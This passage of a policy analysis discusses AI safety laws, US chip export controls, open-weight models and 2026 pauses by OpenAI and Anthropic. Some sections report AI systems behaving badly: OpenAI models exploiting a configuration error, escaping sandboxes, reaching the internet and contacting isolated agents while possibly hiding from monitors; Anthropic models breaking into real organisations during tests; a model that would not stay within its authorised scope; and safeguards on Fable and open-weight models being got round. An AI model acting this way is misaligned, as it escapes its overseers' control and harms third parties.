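The second assumption is about how much regulation slows companies down, and Abiri relies largely on evidence from other industries. The median time for the US Food and Drug Administration to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. The main reform let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. This is a good example of money resolving a budget conflict, and AI regulators could copy it. Review still took about ten months, though, which is a long time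 in AI. British financial firms that tested products in a regulator's "sandbox" raised 15 percent more money. But a sandbox offers supervised relief from normal procedures, so its success is partly evidence that those procedures were a burden.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Abiri presents a survey as early data on AI regulation, but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. In it, 57 percent of institutional investors wanted clear rules. He also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law that raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year and especially burdened small banks.

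His best point concerns China, which American opponents of regulation often describe as unregulated. Since 2023, China has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public. Baidu waited about half a year for permission to release its chatbot, Ernie, about as long as the hypothetical six-month test in the first section, and Chinese models kept catching up. Chinese officials also compromised by dropping a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules. The assessments largely concern political content, though, so they are evidence about the burden of delay but not the burden of testing for catastrophic risks.

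Abiri answers his third question, whether racing makes a country safer, mostly by reasoning. Without duties to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, a lead in biology models also helps anyone who steals or copies them. The argument is plausible, but it applies only to rules that would stop misuse.

### Capital, energy and the size of the market

Countries differ in many things besides their AI laws. Stanford's figures for private AI investment in 2024 allow a rough comparison:

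| | Private AI investment | Share of GDP | AI-specific safety law binding on developers in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $109 billion | 0.37% | No federal law |
| China | $9.3 billion | 0.05% | Assessment before public release |
| United Kingdom | $4.5 billion | 0.12% | None |

Britain had no AI law to deter investors, yet it attracted only a third as much investment as the United States relative to the size of its economy. China had binding rules and little private investment, but its models came closest to matching American ones. The table excludes Chinese state funding, which is large. Three countries are too few to prove anything about regulation in general, but they suggest that the absence of a law isn't enough to create a frontier industry.

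Europe was also behind the United States before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. European institutions produced three notable models in 2024, against 40 in the United States. Companies may have held back in anticipation, since the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, but other explanations are widely accepted. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters a great deal for data centres. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, though she accepts that digital regulation has real costs for small firms.

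A government that scrapped the AI Act to catch up would therefore probably be disappointed. Researchers could measure the Act's own effect by comparing developers just above and just below the 10^25 threshold, although there may be too few of them for a firm answer.

### The charge that large developers write rules for their rivals

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House to discuss rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports complaints from smaller developers that weren't at the meeting. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models take business from them. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes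 regulation to suit itself.

The American laws largely exempt small firms. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the laws' computing threshold, takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip at 40 percent of its rated speed, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. Few start-ups can pay that. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, however, the same run will cost $35 million in five years, and the threshold will apply to many more firms. Their main protection in California will then be the revenue test, which exempts smaller companies above the computing threshold from the full framework but still requires them to report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

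Europe offers young developers less protection. Its threshold is ten times lower, or about $14 million on the same assumptions, and has no revenue test, so a developer can cross it long before earning much.

Thresholds also don't help the companies just above them. If compliance costs $10 million a year regardless of a company's size, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 2 percent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $50 billion spends 0.02 percent. If capture is a problem in these laws, it probably most affects the companies just above the thresholds, which are the leaders' most serious challengers. A regulator could reduce the problem by phasing in duties as revenue grows or by paying for part of the testing.

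The companies' response to SB 1047 doesn't fit well with the charge that large developers use regulation to hold back smaller rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would have applied to few of their smaller rivals. Anthropic secured amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The law California eventually passed is much lighter than SB 1047. Large developers do seem to have influenced the rules, but mostly by weakening them for everyone, including themselves.

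Exempting small firms reduces safety, a concern Newsom raised in his veto. A company with $100 million in revenue can release a model as dangerous as a much larger company's, and if the model is open-weight, nobody can withdraw it. The exemption puts market entry ahead of safety, which is easy to defend while only rich companies can build the most capable models but gets harder to defend as training becomes cheaper.

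### How much benefit sharing the laws contain

None of these laws requires a developer to send money, chips or cheaper access to other countries. The AI Act's stated purposes are to improve the EU's internal market, protect people in the EU and support innovation. The Accord opens with a hope for "a positive future for the American people and the world", but its four layers deal only with control.

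California's SB 53 comes closest to a benefit-sharing law. It creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford their own. The same idea was in SB 1047 and survived the compromise that led to SB 53. The plan depends on the legislature funding it, and it would share resources only among Californians, who already have some of the best access to AI in the world.

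Other countries get some indirect benefit from these laws. California requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, minus the parts they redact as trade secrets, and a health ministry in Kenya could use them for free to choose between suppliers. The EU exempts open-weight models below the systemic-risk threshold from some of its documentation duties, which helps them spread. A developer that adds safeguards for European customers will often keep them in the version it sells elsewhere, because maintaining two versions is extra work.

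Legislators had little electoral reason to require that AI's benefits be shared with other countries. Their voters benefit from safety and a strong local industry, while foreigners who would gain from cheap access can't vote in California or EU elections. A US state legislature also couldn't easily bargain for anything in return, because only the federal government can make treaties.

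## Export controls, restricted models and open weights

The safety laws in force do almost nothing to share AI's benefits with other countries, but the US government and the leading developers regularly decide who abroad may buy chips, use models or download their weights. Each decision affects how far dangerous capabilities spread, how much access other countries get, and which company makes the sale.

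### A chip rule with three tiers

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect ai*, the rule's stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while making access to the best American models and large chip clusters conditional on accepting safety and security measures.

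The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, none of them in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, could buy chips freely. China, Russia and some 20 other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country, from Poland to Kenya, was in the middle tier and could import the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year didn't count towards the cap, and companies that met American security standards could earn larger allowances. The rule also controlled the weights of the most capable closed models, but not open weights.

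The cap was a fairly loose non-proliferation measure. A country that pooled 50,000 chips could have finished a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in about two months. It would have had trouble keeping up with the frontier, though. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates (UAE), India and Singapore objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind.

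The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters had not yet had to comply with most of it, so nobody can measure what effect it would have had. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies before a replacement arrived in November 2026. The old rule might have prevented some of this, but only if officials had enforced it better than they enforced the controls that remained.

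### H200 chips for a 25 percent fee

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the government received a 25 percent share. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government collected its share there as an import duty. Officials apparently hoped that selling an older chip would slow China's efforts to make its own without giving away the American lead.

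The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions under which the bureau, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, would no longer presume that it should refuse a licence. Exporters had to certify that sales to China wouldn't delay any American order, and that China and Macau would receive at most half as many H200s as American customers. Buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment, but only to confirm that the chips performed as the exporter claimed.

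None of these conditions required buyers to test for dangerous capabilities in the models they trained. The duty went into general federal revenue, so it didn't fund access in poorer countries either. The policy was a trade deal with security checks, and its main purpose was American market share.

US approval of H200 sales to China did little for that goal, because China mostly refused the chips. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that Nvidia first planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 of them. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November 2026 about 600,000 were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports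 that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the H200 and related licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

The H200 is about as fast as the H100 at raw arithmetic, so 600,000 H200s running together could in principle complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five days. The US government was willing to allow that much computing power into China, but the Chinese government kept most of it out because it didn't want to depend on American technology. China's industrial policy probably did more for safety in 2026 than the American licence conditions.

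But Chinese companies wanted the chips badly. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s was selling for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. The price increase is good evidence that supply was short, although both governments were restricting it.

Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. The market researcher TrendForce projected that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Huang may have been right that the earlier bans helped Chinese chipmakers, but by 2026 Washington's decision to relax its rule was not enough to win the customers back.

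### Rented chips and the rules now in force

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. Since 2022 they have rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

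That weakens the case for renting chips over shipping them, since a supplier will switch off a rented chip only if it knows who is using it and has a reason to give up a paying customer. If the United States cut off the whole quarter of China's computing power that is rented, the loss would set China back by about five months if its computing power doubles every year, or about two and a half months if it doubles every six months. The real delay could be longer if the best Chinese developers rely on rented chips more than other companies do.

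On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule to close this gap. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the exporter must assume that it needs a licence. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

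The same rule formally rescinded the diffusion rule. Because of the risk that chips end up in China, it also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries where almost every buyer of advanced chips needs a licence. There are now about 45 such countries. The table compares the rules for some typical buyers.

| Buyer | Diffusion rule, as written | Before November 2026 | At the end of November 2026 |
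|---|---|---|---|
| British company | No cap | No licence | No licence |
| Kenyan company | National cap, small orders exempt | No licence | No licence |
| Brazilian company | National cap, small orders exempt | No licence | Licence |
| American cloud company building in Brazil | Limited share of its chips in any one country | No licence | No licence, but must report |
| Emirati company | National cap, small orders exempt | Licence | Licence, usually with approval presumed |
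| Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia | Less to rent, because of Malaysia's cap | Few limits | The data centre's supplier needs a licence above about 750 chips |

(Any data centre in the first five rows also needs a licence if it serves Chinese companies above the limit.)

For Kenya, the end of the diffusion rule removed a cap that few Kenyan companies could have afforded to reach. Brazil is worse off than before November, at least on paper, because a Brazilian university now needs a licence for chips that an American cloud company can install in Brazil without one. The exemption makes sense if American companies are less likely to divert chips, but it also pushes Brazilian developers towards renting from American suppliers.

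The restricted group has long included some of the world's poorest countries, such as Somalia and South Sudan, because membership is based on American arms embargoes. A Somali start-up therefore faces much the same chip controls as a Chinese AI laboratory, although the start-up poses no obvious danger.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that other customers were waiting for the chips, so total revenue wouldn't change. If she is right, the control costs Nvidia almost nothing while chips are scarce. Nvidia would lose market share later if Chinese companies use the time to build up their own suppliers.

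The effect of export controls depends on enforcement. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. Good relations help the two countries coordinate on safety, but the effort to preserve them may have weakened a control that was also meant to improve safety.

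### Selling American AI abroad

The United States also promotes exports. Its American AI Exports Program, since renamed American SI Exports (for "Super Intelligence"), supports groups of companies that offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026) and chose the first 33 groups in November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). These groups get help from American diplomats, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. A second phase, for single deals that needn't include the whole package, opened for applications on 30 November.

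The programme could widen access, since a government that can't assemble a data centre itself may be able to buy one as a package. But its official purpose is to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that applications are stronger if they target markets where American support could influence a choice between American and Chinese suppliers. The selection criteria cover export controls, end use and cybersecurity, but not the price or the buyer's income. Even a very poor country is therefore a weak candidate if no Chinese company is competing to supply it.

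Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, doubt that the programme adds much even as industrial policy, because it could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. A better test of this than the number of consortia would be whether packages reach countries where the same companies had not been selling.

Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025, covers the supply chain from minerals to AI models. Its founding declaration isn't binding. The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* lists seven signatories, and Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports 22 by June 2026. According to the Atlantic Council, members were chosen for what they contribute, such as Japan's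 chip manufacturing, Australia's minerals and the Gulf states' capital. Members get "concierge" help with buying American AI.

The June list of members in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) includes middle-income countries such as India, the Philippines and Kazakhstan, but no African state and no low-income country. The Atlantic Council notes that the members still depend on non-members for minerals, and recommends a fund to build processing plants in the countries that mine them. The fund would give some excluded countries a share of the industry in return for minerals the coalition needs.

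Pax Silica looks a bit like O'Keefe's chip club, but without the duty to regulate frontier AI. Its June declaration on AI opportunity was signed by 35 countries. Jacob Helberg, the official who runs Pax Silica, presented the declaration as an alternative to viewing AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

Membership also gives little protection against American controls. On 15 November, Singapore and nine other countries signed a declaration on jointly safeguarding sensitive technology, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The next day, the United States put Singapore on its list of diversion risks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes an earlier complaint by the policy analyst Pablo Chavez about the H200 sales: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." A club would need to be more predictable than this to get members to accept burdensome safety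 duties.

### Who had to wait for Mythos

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to a finished model. Anthropic had just launched Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards. On 12 June the department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

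Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the order followed a warning from Amazon, which had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the method simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. If that is true, the suspension removed a useful product without reducing the danger much. The government didn't publish enough about the risk for outsiders to judge.

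| | Mythos | Fable |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure | Allowed back after 14 days | 19 days |
| Other approved users, including those abroad | 19 days or more | 19 days |

The suspension delayed every defender, and it delayed foreign ones longest. A hospital in Germany or a bank in India had to wait even if it faced the same attackers as an American one. Foreign defenders still benefited somewhat from the Americans' head start, because anyone can install a patch for widely used software once the maker publishes it. But attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix, which puts organisations that update slowly at greater risk. American defenders were also unlikely to examine software used only in another country, such as its tax system.

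The extra five-day wait probably did little harm. The precedent is more worrying for other countries, because it shows that an American agency can switch off a model abroad overnight. A foreign government planning to run public services on American models now has a reason to keep an alternative ready.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The government therefore obtained some safety commitments, but it had no written standard that Anthropic could have consulted in advance. Observer (2026) reports that the episode convinced Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that the United States needs a permanent standards body.

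That June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he supported extensive testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers". OpenAI later restricted the cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model and chose for itself which customers could use them. A company may know its users better than a ministry does, but it has commercial reasons to favour large ones, and a small country's cyber defence team has no say in either case. Reserved places like those in the six-month test could go to national cyber defence teams from countries at every income level, with the same identity checks for all.

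### What open weights give, and why nobody can take them back

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who uses the model. People in low-income countries can download it, adapt it to local languages, run it offline and keep sensitive data local, and no foreign government can switch it off. For a country that wants self-determination, this is a much better form of benefit sharing than a subsidised subscription.

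*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites figures from the software platform GitHub, which hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier. GitHub also saw a surge in contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America, which it partly credited to open AI tools. This suggests that developers outside rich countries are using open models, but the figures don't measure how much those developers earn from them. The economic estimates Özcan and colleagues mention are for open-source software and open science in general, and they admit that evidence on advanced open-weight models is limited.

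Open-weight models can be free to download, but running them costs money. At four bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs at least four H200 chips. Most people in poor countries could use such a model only through a company that hosts it. They would still benefit from the open weights, because several hosts could offer the same model and compete on price. But a chip control that makes hosting expensive also makes open weights less useful.

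Open weights are dangerous for much the same reasons that they are useful. Users can retrain a model on Swahili, but they can also retrain it to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Özcan and colleagues note that such retraining costs little, and that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The developer can't monitor use, correct a flaw in existing copies or withdraw them. Licences that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. Researchers allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the terms.

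Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by mid-2025, but they warn against treating that as evidence of safety. Their warning is reasonable, because past models may not have been capable enough to enable such misuse. Still, the lack of disasters is some evidence that models of that generation are safe, and it supports leaving them open.

### How long a restriction lasts

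The value of restricting a closed model depends on how soon an open one can do the same things. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI found that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Its 2026 estimate is an average of about four months across many abilities, so open models may be further behind on a particular dangerous ability, or not behind at all.

If Country A's developer in the earlier example finished its model on 1 January and the four-month lag ran from that date, an open model of similar ability would appear on 1 May, two months before the six-month test ended. Keeping the American model off the market might delay the open one somewhat, because developers often train new models on the outputs of existing ones. Even so, restricting only closed models, like the nuclear export controls, mostly delays the spread of capabilities.

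Many of the leading open models are Chinese, which makes restrictions more expensive for American companies. Suppose a free Chinese model does nine tenths of what a foreign hospital needs. If the US government blocks the American model, the hospital loses the remaining tenth, but the American company loses the whole contract. An attacker may also lose only a tenth. The restriction is still worthwhile if that tenth includes something like help with designing a pathogen, which no open model provides. The diffusion rule was consistent with this reasoning, since it didn't control closed models that were weaker than the best open ones.

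A government that restricts whole models when only a few abilities are new could therefore lose market share without gaining much safety. It would do better to block those abilities and sell the rest. Fable was meant to work roughly this way, although Amazon's finding shows that the block may not hold.

Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models and that Chinese developers are worried about this. A ban might protect American companies from cheap competition and American users from hidden flaws. It would do little to prevent proliferation, because people elsewhere could still download the models and existing copies would remain. Only the Chinese government could impose a limit at the source, so this is a rivalry conflict that needs a common rule.

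Chip controls are one of the few American measures that might lengthen the lag. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on banned Blackwell chips. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. If he is right, the four-month lag partly reflects poor enforcement, and better enforcement would keep restrictions on American models effective for longer. It would also make people in poorer countries wait longer for good free models.

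### Between open and closed

Several intermediate options would give other countries some of the benefits of open weights with less risk.

| | What a local developer can do | Can the supplier stop it later? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Use the model first, download it later | Only before the final stage | A rival may publish sooner |
| Monitored access | Use the model and make limited changes | Yes | The supplier sees the data and can cut off service |
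| Hosted computing | Train or run its own models on rented chips | Yes, if the supplier knows what is happening | Hard to tell safe work from dangerous work |

In a staged release, a developer might give a model to selected defenders first, then to paying customers, and publish the weights only after further tests. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar, with openness depending on evidence that the risks are manageable. They say the main obstacle is the lack of a common standard, which leaves one company free to publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If a developer waits a year to publish while rivals are four months behind, the last eight months may add no safety. Once rivals catch up, the developer could publish with little extra risk, and users would have another supplier. But if every company treats the most reckless release so far as the new standard, it can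 only get looser.

Monitored access is the safest option for the most dangerous abilities, because the supplier can block a user or fix a weakness after release. The usual objections, both illustrated by the June suspension, are that determined users may get around the safeguards and that a foreign government may withdraw the service for reasons its users can't contest. A supplier could reduce the second problem by storing an older version with a trusted operator in the user's region, though each extra copy would also need to be guarded.

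Hosted computing gives local developers more freedom, and the November rule shows how a regulator might supervise it. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so a 750-chip limit allows a lot of harmless work. A customer could cut the time to little more than a year by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres, if the software could coordinate them. The rule counts linked data centres together, but officials would have to discover the link. It also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, but a dishonest customer could use the same chips to train a language model.

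Export controls that limit computing power would suit poorer countries better than controls based on a list of countries. A Somali start-up could still rent a few dozen chips, but the limit would stop a secret frontier project in a rich country. It wouldn't prevent someone from removing an open model's safeguards, because that takes no more computing power than teaching the model a new language.

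## Company pauses and pledges under competition

AI developers decide when to train, test and release their models, although governments decide which foreign customers they may serve. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published promises about how they will make those decisions about their models, and in 2026 both stopped parts of their work for days or weeks. How they behaved while rivals continued is the closest thing to field evidence on the conflict between safety and competition.

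### Two safety policies that mention rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one requires. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

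There is a sensible argument for the clause. If a rival's unprotected model already writes malware for anyone who asks, OpenAI loses customers and prevents little harm by refusing the same requests. The argument weakens when several companies use it. Suppose the rival's model meets the needs of 60 percent of would-be attackers, and each other company that loosens its safeguards helps another 4 percent. Each of five companies could accurately say that it added little, but together they would raise the figure to 80 percent.

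The promise to stay more protective limits the damage somewhat. Two companies that each promise to be stricter than the other can't lower each other's standards unless one breaks its promise. Otherwise, the decline has to start with a company that made no such promise, and the others then need to be only slightly stricter than that company. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any adjustment under the clause.

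Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures fell behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment covered deployment as well as development. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a safety roadmap and on risk reports with external review, and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

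Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. One of its executives said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Mowshowitz, the blogger quoted earlier as thezvi, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless. "Worthless" is too strong, because a published policy lets critics hold the company to it, and Anthropic had to explain itself. But a company can rewrite such a policy whenever it becomes inconvenient.

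Current laws do little to change this. California's SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Both companies also keep a separate document for legal purposes. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy, and OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce the most demanding promises.

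### Five interruptions in 2026

| Step | Trigger | Length | Known cost | Rivals around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; the largest run waits until 28 August | No figure | Meta and SpaceXAI release models |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, August | Comes after its models broke into three organisations during tests | Several weeks | No figure | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
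| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model reaches the internet | 11 days | No figure | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model fails to stay reliably within its authorised scope | No end date | The planned October release | Google and Anthropic release models |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | None, by its own account | At least six weeks | Part of a lead measured in months | Google releases models |

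Altman said the July break-in, which reached Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face, had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI said it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success at tasks) that prepares its latest models for release, and had put its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the pause can't have delayed its flagship by much.

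The September pause was broader and better documented. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after one of the models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI patched the flaws and restarted on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

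The restart made the news more than three weeks later, for example in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) on 24 October. If rivals also learned of it that late, they couldn't have timed their own restraint to match OpenAI's. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest real case to an alignment requirement. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No law required these tests, and OpenAI both wrote them and decided what counted as failing. The company also gave up less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and another escape would have been very damaging after the summer's incidents.

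In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests. At the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations made further accidents less likely, but presumably also gave the company less information about how dangerous its models were.

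The November delay mentioned in the first section is different because no incident forced it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei was ready to postpone it further. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) says this pushed back some launches.

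By contrast, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models the day before Amodei announced the delay, Constantin reports. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### How much the sacrifices prove

A company has to repair a leaking test environment whatever its rivals do. The pauses after incidents therefore show that OpenAI and Anthropic will stop when something has visibly gone wrong, but not that they would give up a lead to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence about whether a company would do that, but it is only one case.

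Outsiders also can't fully check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where it described the delay as a risk that could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic moved something. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei presented the same delay to the public as a safety measure.

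Anthropic may have had practical reasons to wait as well. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was using the time to set up new computing systems that protect model weights better. If those systems weren't ready in November, part of the delay was due to engineering work. Smaller-scale research also continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted this would make up some of the lost time.

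How much the company lost is equally hard to measure. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved. The best estimate comes from an earlier case, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though this too is the company's own estimate.

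A six-week delay would offset only part of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside examination of any of these companies' speed. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as fast over a full year even if it made no progress for six weeks (2 × 46/52). The delay may still be valuable if the company secures its weights in that time.

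Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, although it let METR publish its main conclusions about risk and say that material had been redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His second reason raises a direct conflict within safety policy, because the facts that would let the public check a company's claims might also help its rivals speed up. The same reason is convenient for a company that wants to keep its methods secret.

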